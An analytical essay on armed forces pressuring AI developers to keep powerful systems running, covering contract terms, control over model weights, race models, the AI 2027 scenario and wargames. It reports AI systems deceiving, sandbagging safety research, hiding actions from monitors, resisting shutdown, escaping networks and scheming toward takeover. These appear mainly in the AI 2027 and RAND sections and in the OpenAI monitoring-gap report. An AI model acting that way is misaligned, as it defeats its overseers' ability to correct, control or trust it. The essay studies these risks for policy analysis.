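# Military pressure on AI developers to keep a powerful system running

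## Who can switch an AI system off

Armed forces and intelligence agencies increasingly use AI models that private companies build. Most of these are large language models, which learn patterns from enormous collections of text and then produce text, or take actions on a computer, in response to instructions. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* says that defence and national security agencies have reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

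A developer may think a powerful model should be stopped while the defence ministry using it wants it to continue. Contracts and statutes partly determine who decides, but much depends on what exactly is running and on whose computers. The power to stop a system, meaning the practical and legal ability to halt its training, service or use, may lie with the developer, the customer, or a cloud company that rents computers to either of them.

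Suppose a ministry receives several thousand intelligence reports a day. A model reads each one, scores its urgency and sends it to an analyst. The model fires no weapons and gives no orders, but analysts cannot act on reports they never see.

### What the developer builds and what the customer gets

Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model's weights, which determine what the model outputs for a given input. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone who has the files and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help.

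Anthropic cannot patch Claude remotely the way a vendor can patch ordinary software, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the litigation between Anthropic and the Pentagon. To update a model, Anthropic has to train a new one that completely replaces the old. An update to the report sorter is therefore a new set of files, which the ministry can choose not to install on its own network.

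A refusal is an output in which the model declines a task. Developers train models to refuse certain tasks, so the tendency is stored in the weights and remains when they are copied or moved. If the sorter declines to process a report that describes how to make a nerve agent, the report stays unsorted even though nobody at the company has intervened. Armed forces care about such refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) drew on a freedom-of-information lawsuit to reveal that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) described the contract language as disputed. Such a request is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, but poor evidence that it received a tool with that property.

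A use restriction is a contract term that forbids certain uses. The terms for Claude's military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Under such terms, the Pentagon could use the model to sort foreign reports but would break the contract if it fed in Americans' private messages en masse, even though the model might sort those too. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the restriction as purely contractual: Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see what the military does with the model.

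Misalignment is a separate problem, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Suppose training rewarded the sorter whenever an analyst marked a report as useful, and the sorter came to favour reports that confirm what analysts already believe. Each score would look defensible by itself, but unwelcome reports would be ranked low. The court took it as undisputed that language models can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little human supervision. Restricting how the sorter is used would not fix this fault, because it appears in the use the contract permits.

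### Four things that can be running

An AI system that is "running" can be at least four things, and one company may run all of them at once, though people speak of the system as one machine with one switch.

During a training run, computers that the developer owns or rents feed the model examples or tasks and adjust its numerical weights, often for weeks or months. The developer's engineers can halt the run and save the weights, which lets them resume later from about the same point. The ministry notices nothing that day because its existing sorter keeps working, but the successor is delayed. Officials who object can argue, pay or legislate, but they cannot restart the run without the company's computers and staff.

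Developers also run models internally, to test them and to help staff with their work. In the example, employees might be trying out a new sorter on invented reports before any customer sees it. The company can stop this use by withdrawing access and ending the processes, again without anyone's permission. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access, and resumed both training and internal use on 1 October, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

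A company's formal control over its models is less useful if it cannot see what they are doing. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents (models acting on their own over many steps) could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported this finding and OpenAI's statement that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, which the two evaluators had not verified.

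With a hosted service, the customer sends each request over a network to computers run by the developer or its cloud partner. The ministry sends a report and gets a score back. Whoever runs the computers can close the account, swap the model or add a filter, with almost immediate effect. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful as it happens and can sometimes intervene. This arrangement best fits a fear voiced by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering. In iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*, he described contracts under which a model could in theory "just stop in the middle of an operation" if an operator broke the terms of service. He did not name the provider.

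The last case is a copy installed on computers that belong to the customer or its contractor, perhaps on a classified network. In February 2026 Anthropic was the only AI company with a model on the Pentagon's classified networks, through a partnership with the data-analytics company Palantir, according to CBS News' *What's behind the Anthropic-Pentagon feud*. The ministry, its contractor or the cloud provider can unload the copy, but the developer cannot access, alter or shut it down, as the district court found in Anthropic's case. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the recorder cannot block anything.

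A system administrator can stop a deployed copy very quickly, but doing without it is harder. Sources in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) estimated that the military would need three months or longer to regain such a powerful tool on its classified networks. For the report sorter, that could mean months of analysts reading everything themselves, or of a weaker model doing the job less well.

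A developer still has some influence after delivering a copy of its system. It can end support, withhold the next model or sue for breach of contract, and it has already shaped the copy's behaviour through training. In April 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit asked the parties in a case involving Anthropic whether, and how, the company could affect its models before or after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates.

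Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals judges also accepted as reasonable the Pentagon's concern that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations. Part of the evidence was that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This appears to have happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve it. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how a specially prepared copy on a classified network would behave. The concern still has some basis, because once the developer can no longer reach the copy, its safety choices can interrupt the work only through refusals trained into the model. The military can test for such refusals before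 installing the model.

### Five demands a state can make

A government that wants a system kept running may ask the developer to keep supplying it, drop restrictions, hand over a copy, continue development, or keep a danger secret. These demands are listed roughly from least to most by how far they override a safety judgment, though the ranking depends on what the developer has concluded about the system.

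An order to keep supplying a system on existing terms does not necessarily override a safety judgment. If the sorter's maker wants to leave because the work pays badly, an order to continue for six months imposes on its business. But if the maker wants to leave because it has found that the sorter buries reports, the same order completely overrides its safety judgment, and so belongs somewhere near the top of the ranking instead of at the bottom.

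When a state asks a developer to drop restrictions, it overrides a judgment about particular uses. This demand has the fullest public documentation. In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to give up its limits on surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* (Shah, 2026) cites a source close to the company who called its position a product safety judgment, on the grounds that models behave unpredictably in novel situations and are therefore too unreliable for life-or-death targeting. Anthropic did not object to Claude sorting intelligence reports, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider.

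The Pentagon's side of that argument is about who should make such judgments in a lawful military operation. Michael said that the department would not let one company set policies beyond what Congress has passed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical tool. This argument has force in a dispute about policy, but less when the vendor is reporting that its product does not work well enough for the job, since a lawful use can still be unsafe.

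Handing over a copy may not override the maker's judgment at the time. If the maker thinks the sorter is sound when it delivers the weights in March, then discovers the fault in June, it can only advise. The state can now disregard every later judgment the maker reaches about that copy, which is why this demand ranks above a dispute over two forbidden uses. In practice, developers supply such copies willingly, for money. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) examines the Pentagon's strategies for acquiring intellectual property rights in AI systems, and treats them as something for a contractor and its lawyers to consider before seeking an award, which is bargaining rather than a forced handover.

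A demand not to pause development contradicts a judgment the developer has already made about the system as a whole. A pause is a temporary halt to training, testing or service for safety reasons, and a company usually calls one because it does not yet know how serious a problem is. If the ministry insists that work on the new sorter continue, the company loses the time it would have used to find out. The developer can still decline to release the result, which gives it some protection. Published accounts of OpenAI's case attribute the restart to the company's own security work and report no government pressure behind it. The US government has also pushed to restrict systems: Harris and Cho note that the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June.

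The demand for secrecy comes last because it affects more than the developer. If the ministry forbids the company to mention the sorter's fault, other agencies that bought the same model will keep trusting it, and legislators cannot intervene because they do not know about the fault. Some would reasonably rank this demand lower, because the developer can still shut down whatever it controls, and a short delay in disclosure can be prudent while engineers repair a flaw that an enemy could exploit. Secrecy becomes a problem when it continues after the repair, or when the flaw is never repaired.

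There is little public evidence of such a demand. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, which is very different from an order to conceal a danger. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### The case nobody has documented

A military order to keep running a system that its developer had judged dangerous would go further than any of the disputes over use. Web and news searches on 4 December 2026 found no public case of a military giving such an order.

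The closest example of military pressure to keep an AI system running is a directive that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, posted on 27 February 2026. It barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic but declared that the company would continue providing its services to the Pentagon for up to six months. Earlier that day, President Trump had threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the changeover. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic's lawyers later pointed to the contradiction between banning Claude and requiring its supply. The example is imperfect because Anthropic had not declared Claude too dangerous to run and had itself offered an orderly handover.

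Hegseth's earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets the president put national-defence orders ahead of other business, is also not an example of pressure to keep a dangerous system running. It concerned two uses of Anthropic's products that the company disapproved of. According to WSB-TV's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company’s AI tech*, officials saw the law as a way to use the products despite such disapproval. A real order to keep a dangerous system running might well be classified, and the company might not be free to disclose it. The lack of a public case is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside secret programmes.

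## Why rivalry between states argues for keeping a dangerous system on

A defence ministry can believe everything a developer's engineers tell it about a dangerous system and still want to keep the system running, because shutting it down would not stop other countries from building their own. Several states are trying to build AI that could decide military and economic contests between them. If one of them stops, the next to take the lead may be less careful. The danger then remains, but the state that stopped cannot inspect, repair or switch off a system in another country. It has also given up whatever defence its own system would have provided.

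Even someone who cares nothing for national advantage can favor keeping a dangerous system on. If the rival's system is more dangerous, a person who wants only to avoid a catastrophe should still prefer that the careful country finish first. A frightening test result at home doesn't settle the matter, because officials will compare it with what they expect from the rival. Officials usually put the argument more briefly, as the Pentagon's Cameron Stanley did when he called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach, in remarks that MeriTalk reported in September 2026.

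The strength of the argument depends on what the system is doing. A rival won't gain a decisive lead if a ministry's analysts have to read their own intelligence reports for a month. But a month-long shutdown of a model that helps design its successor may delay every later model too. The argument therefore applies mostly to training and to a company's internal use, where the developer controls whether the system runs.

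### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal treatment from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models *n* teams racing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

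A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A reckless team can easily beat a more skilled one when the maximum capability μ is small, but skill mostly decides the race when μ is large.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, because success comes with probability *s* and the team values its own success by *e* more than a rival's. But lowering safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n*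 of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team settles at *s* = μ/(*en*). This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. The top team always wins, and it takes precautions up to *s* = Δ/*e*, the most it can take without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to undercut it. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader who is 0.7 ahead runs a 30% risk of disaster, and one who is 0.2 ahead runs an 80% risk.

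In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability *x*. Its safety level is then *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risks. The table gives the chance of disaster in all three cases, calculated from the formulas with μ = 2.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero once μ reaches *en* | 0% | 0% | 60% |
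| Their own only | 1 − μ*n*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] while μ < *en* − *e* + 1; beyond that, (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)μⁿ] | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] while μ < *e*; beyond that, add (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ] | 42% | 23% | 67% |

In the model, more enmity makes the race more dangerous, and more competitors usually do too. Surprisingly, teams are always safest when they know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own. Two bitter rivals in that position take full precautions, but with complete knowledge they cause a disaster about four times in ten, because a team that sees a rival just behind it can tell when a small cut in precautions would win the race. Partial knowledge is sometimes safer than full knowledge and sometimes riskier. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, for example, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and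 42% when they know everybody's.

In the model, good intelligence about a rival does more harm in close races than it does good in lopsided ones. A ministry that learns its rival is far behind can be cautious with little risk of losing its lead, but learning that the rival is close gives it a reason to take fewer precautions.

However, no team in the model can stop. Each picks a level of precaution and then builds, so the model explains why rivals skimp on safety but doesn't address whether a state is right to keep a suspect system on. It also assumes that every team feels the same enmity toward its rivals, but within one country the developer and the ministry may feel quite differently about a rival's victory.

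### Working out when to stop

A simple calculation, the author's own and cruder than the racing model, puts the option of stopping back in. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if the system runs. Let *q* be the chance that a rival overtakes if it stops, and *d* the chance that the rival's system then causes a disaster. Finally, let *v* be the value of a safe win by the rival, on a scale where one's own safe win counts 1 and a disaster counts 0. (It plays the part of 1 − *e* in the racing model.)

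Running the system is worth 1 − *p*. Stopping is worth 1 − *q*, for the cases where no rival overtakes and the country later succeeds safely, plus *q*(1 − *d*)*v* for the cases where the rival wins without a disaster. Stopping is therefore better when

*p* > *q*[1 − (1 − *d*)*v*].

If *q* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.3, an official who puts *v* at 0.4 gets a threshold of 0.36 and would keep running a system with a one-in-three chance of causing a disaster. An engineer who puts *v* at 0.8 gets a threshold of 0.22 and would switch it off. If both believe that *p* is 0.3, they agree about the risk but still disagree about whether to switch the system off. More testing will not resolve that disagreement unless it moves *p* below 0.22 or above 0.36.

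With these numbers, even a person with no preference between the countries (*v* = 1) has a threshold of 0.15, because the rival may cause the disaster instead. This is the most defensible form of the argument from rivalry. Someone who thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster (*v* = 0) tolerates a risk of 0.5, and someone who thinks it is worse tolerates more, about 0.68 at *v* = −0.5. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI.

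The formula assumes that a country that keeps running its system never loses the race, which biases it toward running, and that a country that stops can later succeed at no risk, which biases it toward stopping. It also treats *p* and *d* as independent. Rivals who use similar methods under similar pressure probably share similar faults, so evidence that one's own system is misaligned is also evidence about theirs. This can strengthen the case for running. If *d* rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the engineer's threshold rises from 0.22 to 0.34. But a rival who learns of the fault might also stop, which would lower *q*, and the formula holds *q* fixed regardless of what either country does or discloses.

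The formula's most serious omission is time. It treats a stop as permanent, when a developer usually asks for a pause to find out more. Suppose there is an even chance that the system is sound, and that otherwise it has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. Then *p* is 0.3 overall, and the official with the threshold of 0.36 keeps it running, for an expected value of 0.70. Now suppose that a month of tests would reveal which kind of system it is, but would carry a 5% chance that the rival overtakes during that month. The system goes back on only if the tests clear it. Testing first has an expected value of about 0.79, compared with 0.70 for running at once and 0.64 for stopping outright. So an official who would be right to reject a permanent stop can be wrong to reject a month's pause. This depends largely on whether the tests can settle the question in a month.

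Different people supply the four numbers. The developer's safety staff know most about *p*. Intelligence agencies and the AI companies estimate *q*, and very few people outside the rival's laboratories know anything useful about *d*. *v* is a political judgment that no expert can measure.

Many of the people who put *q* high would also gain from a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the contest with China in newspaper advertisements and industry white papers. In two of its examples, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told President Trump that America must win "the AI War", and the investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against safety regulation, named Chinese dominance as the greatest single risk of AI. Such interests are a reason to examine the evidence for these estimates, though they do not make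 the estimates wrong. Wang also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against a government race for superintelligence.

### The vote in *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a story centered on whether to keep a dangerous system running. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 inside the company to do most of its research, and DeepCent is two months behind.

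The evidence against Agent-4 is indirect. Adding random noise to copies of the model makes them better at some safety research, as if they had been trying to do it badly. Probes of the model's internal activity keep flagging deception and AI takeover, though they are prone to false alarms. OpenBrain's safety team wants to freeze Agent-4 and go back to the older Agent-3 while the team does more tests. The company's leaders are interested, but the lead over China is short.

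Then somebody leaks the team's memo to the press. The White House, worried about both the company's power and its model, sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Researchers tell the committee that Agent-4 may be misaligned and that the entire project now depends on it. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the American lead unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or negotiates a last-minute treaty. The chief executive proposes a compromise in which the model gets extra training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

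There is no documented case of a state keeping a system running after its developer judged it dangerous. The OpenBrain scenario comes close, but the company's safety staff object while its executives mostly do not, so the pressure comes from both the government and the company's own management.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the fault. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. China, now three months behind and also afraid of misalignment, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and commanders who had disliked taking humans out of the loop speed up Agent-5's deployment.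 The Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing. Eventually the two sides' AIs arrange a sham peace through a joint successor, which kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in dozens of outside researchers, catches the copies telling contradictory lies, and then shuts the model down. The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English but speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

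By December the American lead has gone, as the advocates of racing had predicted. The president rescues the country's position by another means, using the Defense Production Act to move rival American companies' computing power to OpenBrain, which ends up with five times as much as China. The argument from rivalry returns in April 2028, when some of the staff beg for more time before the company goes further with a superintelligent model. OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind, and this time the model turns out to be aligned. Officials in Beijing suspect that their own model is misaligned but see no way to slow down without losing, so they pick a remedy that looks promising, but it fails.

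The scenario supports the argument more than a quick summary of its endings suggests, because stopping gives up the lead and the rival is reckless. The writers say they prefer the choice to slow down but do not recommend the rest of that ending as a plan. They wrote the racing ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for the most likely route from the same point to a future in which humans stay in control. The committee votes 6–4 in each ending, so two members changing their minds would have reversed either decision. The scenario shows in some detail how a committee could reason its way to either decision, but it is not evidence of how real officials would vote.

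*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later variation on the project's blog, changes two of the original scenario's assumptions. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors only a month behind it, reflecting how crowded the real race had become by the start of that year. Agent-4 also resists when the company tries to shut it down. In the original it barely resisted, which some readers found hard to believe of so capable a system. A possible defence of the original is that a model can be superb at research but mediocre at office politics, and that the committee might act before the model learned of the vote. If the newer version is closer to the truth, the calculation above makes stopping late look better than it is, because it assumes that the off switch works.

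### What players do in exercises

In a written scenario, the writers decide what everyone does. Tabletop exercises leave some of those decisions to participants who don't know how the scenario ends, so they offer a little evidence about how governments might behave.

Intelligence Rising is the longest-running of these games on AI races. It typically has four teams representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* described a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had tried to hold China back by blocking all chip exports to it. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip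 factories are.

The American team in Paris tried to slow the rival, which in the formula means trying to lower *q*. Such attempts also have drawbacks. But the moderator decided how much the odds changed, so the session is better evidence of the players' instincts than of what an export ban would do.

RAND, an American research organisation that works closely with the defence establishment, has run two-hour exercises in which participants advise the president on an AI crisis. One scenario concerned a Chinese "moonshot" programme and an American company that asked for government support after claiming to have reached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at every intellectual task. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that players found they had to judge whether the technical claims behind China's timetable were true. They wanted the government to be able to judge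 such claims itself, for both foreign and American systems. In other words, they did not know *q* and could not easily find out.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another scenario, "Robot Insurgency". Groups of 10 to 16 players played the president's senior national security advisers. They first faced a massive cyberattack that nobody could trace. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and were spreading through the world's computer networks.

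The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed the attack on China, terrorists or a rogue AI. When told that a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted a plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down, but many thought the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out. Early in a crisis, a misaligned system and a foreign attack may look alike, so an official who suspects China has a reason to keep the country's best defensive AI running, even if that AI is causing the crisis.

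These results have limitations. The RAND players met their rogue AI after it had escaped, when nobody could simply switch it off, so they never had to choose between shutting down a suspect system and keeping a lead over China. Small groups playing for an afternoon also do not face real voters, superiors or enemies. The AI Futures Project ran its own tabletop exercises while writing *AI 2027*, so the scenario and the exercises are not fully independent evidence.

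### Objections to the argument, and the answers to them

Governments misjudge how far ahead or behind their rivals are. The scientists who started the American atomic bomb project feared a German bomb that Germany was not building, and the RAND players could not tell how far along the Chinese were. A state that keeps a dangerous system on because of a competitor that doesn't exist takes the risk without any benefit.

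Defenders of the argument can answer that uncertainty by itself changes little. The threshold in the formula is proportional to *q*, so an official who thinks the chance of a rival overtaking is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 should act as if it were 0.5. Governments can also underestimate a rival and discover it too late. This answer is sound if overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, but much weaker if the estimates lean high because the people who supply them benefit from a race. Better intelligence would correct some of that bias, but in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, good information about rivals also leads teams to cut corners on safety.

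Another objection is that a country gains nothing by building Agent-4 first if the system is misaligned and has its own goals. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that pursuing a monopoly on power may hand the final victory to the AIs. They want governments to accept no more risk than the physicist Arthur Compton did when Robert Oppenheimer asked him about the chance that the first atomic device would ignite the atmosphere. Compton's limit was three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, and the test went ahead.

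Officials can reply that they have already counted this danger in *p*, and that nobody involved in the decision believes *p* is 1. The evidence against Agent-4 was ambiguous, as early evidence of misalignment probably would be. They might add that Compton's limit does not apply here. The formula gives a threshold of three in a million only if one believes either that no rival will overtake, or that a rival who does will be almost perfectly safe and almost as welcome as oneself. A nation that expects its rival to run the same experiment anyway has less to gain from refusing to run it.

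That reply is reasonable if *p* stays constant, but *p* can change. In *AI 2027*, the committee judges the risk of a closely monitored research model. Within months, the company is giving that model's successor more autonomy, while the successor itself supplies the reassuring evidence. Running a system for one more month can carry a small risk yet start a government on a course that carries a large one. The value of 1 for a safe win may also be too high, because a system that avoids outright disaster may still pursue somewhat different aims from those its owners intended, in which case they may have won less than they think.

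The boldest objection is that stopping need not hand the lead to a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that major powers can prevent each other from racing ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival close to dominance through AI would disable the rival's project. It would start with espionage and could then turn to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training so that it performs poorly. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply and, as a last resort, bomb them. Each side knows that the other can do this, so neither expects a bid for dominance to succeed. This lowers *q* in the formula, so a country can stop at an acceptable risk.

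The formula also leaves out a risk that deterrence adds to running the system. A rival that believes a project may escape its owners' control has a reason to attack it, no matter who is ahead. A government that insists on running a suspect system could therefore lose it to sabotage or end up in a wider conflict.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this arrangement needs active maintenance. They want governments to make clear which acts would provoke which response, build large data centres away from cities, and let inspectors check whether a project is dangerous or an ordinary consumer service. Like the advocates of racing, they expect a voluntary moratorium to fail, because armed forces want the same hazardous capabilities that would trigger it and no side could check that the others had stopped.

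*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also suggests that deterrence might discourage a race, and that it is especially worth considering if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seems imminent. But it argues that sabotage would probably slow progress rather than stop it permanently. It points out that threatening sabotage means threatening military escalation, and that if developers secure their projects against hackers and spies, missiles would be the only credible threat left, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable.

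The two sides also disagree about how much force sabotage would take. Hendrycks and colleagues think cyberattacks would probably be enough, without bombing. The officials in *AI 2027* assume that stopping the Chinese project would probably require physical strikes, which they regard as extreme, so they leave Agent-4 running. Deterrence helps a committee in their position only if the state has prepared the means of sabotage, and let the rival know about them, before its own safety team asks for a halt. A verified agreement would also have to be in place by then. In September 2026, when observers expected Trump and Xi Jinping to discuss AI safety, there was no such agreement.

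## Contract terms and daily reliance that make a system hard to withdraw

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth based purchasing policy on the argument from rivalry in a memorandum to the department's commanders and senior officials, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and orders the whole department to become an "AI-first" force.

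Hegseth redefines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's older name for its ethical rules on the technology, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He rejects models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and wants models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the undersecretary for acquisition 180 days, which ran out on 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

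A clause that lets the government use a model for every lawful purpose removes the supplier's say over particular uses, but a company could sign it and still keep a right to suspend a model that turns out to be faulty. Without that right, a supplier that switches off a working service fails to deliver what it sold, whatever its reasons.

Hegseth told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to get the newest models to users "within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. The 30 days start at public release, so a developer can hold back a doubtful model without breaking the rule, but a supplier that wants two months after release to test the military version may lose the next contract. Hegseth also listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that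 can waive any requirement not written into statute.

He tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment. If he means it as AI researchers do, he has decided in advance, for every system, that falling behind is more dangerous than misalignment. But officials also use the word for agreement between offices, and the sentence comes in a paragraph about cycle times and adoption rates, so he may only have meant that nobody should wait for everyone else to agree. Either way, the sentence expresses a general attitude to risk, not an order to keep running a particular model that its maker has judged dangerous. An official who received such a warning would still find encouragement to carry on in the memorandum, which contains no instruction to stop.

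### What the contract can allow or forbid

The Pentagon released more than 400 pages of its AI contracts after a lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). A fuller public text is the clause for AI purchases from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government. GSA released a draft on 6 March 2026 and a revision on 17 June, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The final version took effect on 19 October. The clause covers purchases through GSA, but the Pentagon negotiated its large AI deals itself, so the clause is better evidence of what the government tends to ask for than of what the Pentagon's suppliers signed.

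The table gives sample wording for the ministry's report sorter. Real contracts are longer, but the choices are the same.

| Function | Wording that leaves room for a safety stop | Wording that prevents one |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | The ministry may use the model for any lawful purpose unless the supplier has reported it unsafe for that purpose | The ministry has an irrevocable right to use the model for any lawful purpose |
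| Refusals | The supplier may keep refusals that it has tested and disclosed | The model must not refuse a lawful request |
| Suspension | The supplier may suspend service at once if it finds a serious fault | Only the ministry may suspend service |
| Updates | The supplier may withdraw an unsafe version and offer an earlier one | The supplier must keep every version running until the ministry accepts a replacement |
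| Monitoring | The supplier's security-cleared staff may search the logs for faults | Nobody at the supplier may see how the ministry uses the model |
| After termination | The ministry must delete its copy if the contract ends over a safety fault | The supplier must continue service until the ministry has found a replacement |

**Permitted uses.** GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), requires the supplier to grant an irrevocable licence to use its system "for any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasts. For a safety stop, "irrevocable" matters more than "lawful", because the sorter's maker could not withdraw its permission if it later discovered that the sorter buries reports. After industry protested, GSA's June revision limited the licence to the work that each contract defines, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed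 AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

The Pentagon kept the broader approach and announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. The eight were SpaceX (xAI's parent company), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

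OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, hours after its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed Anthropic's stand. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI claimed to have won limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic. A company spokesman later said the limits ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions. Biddle reads the same deal as allowing any use the government considers legal.

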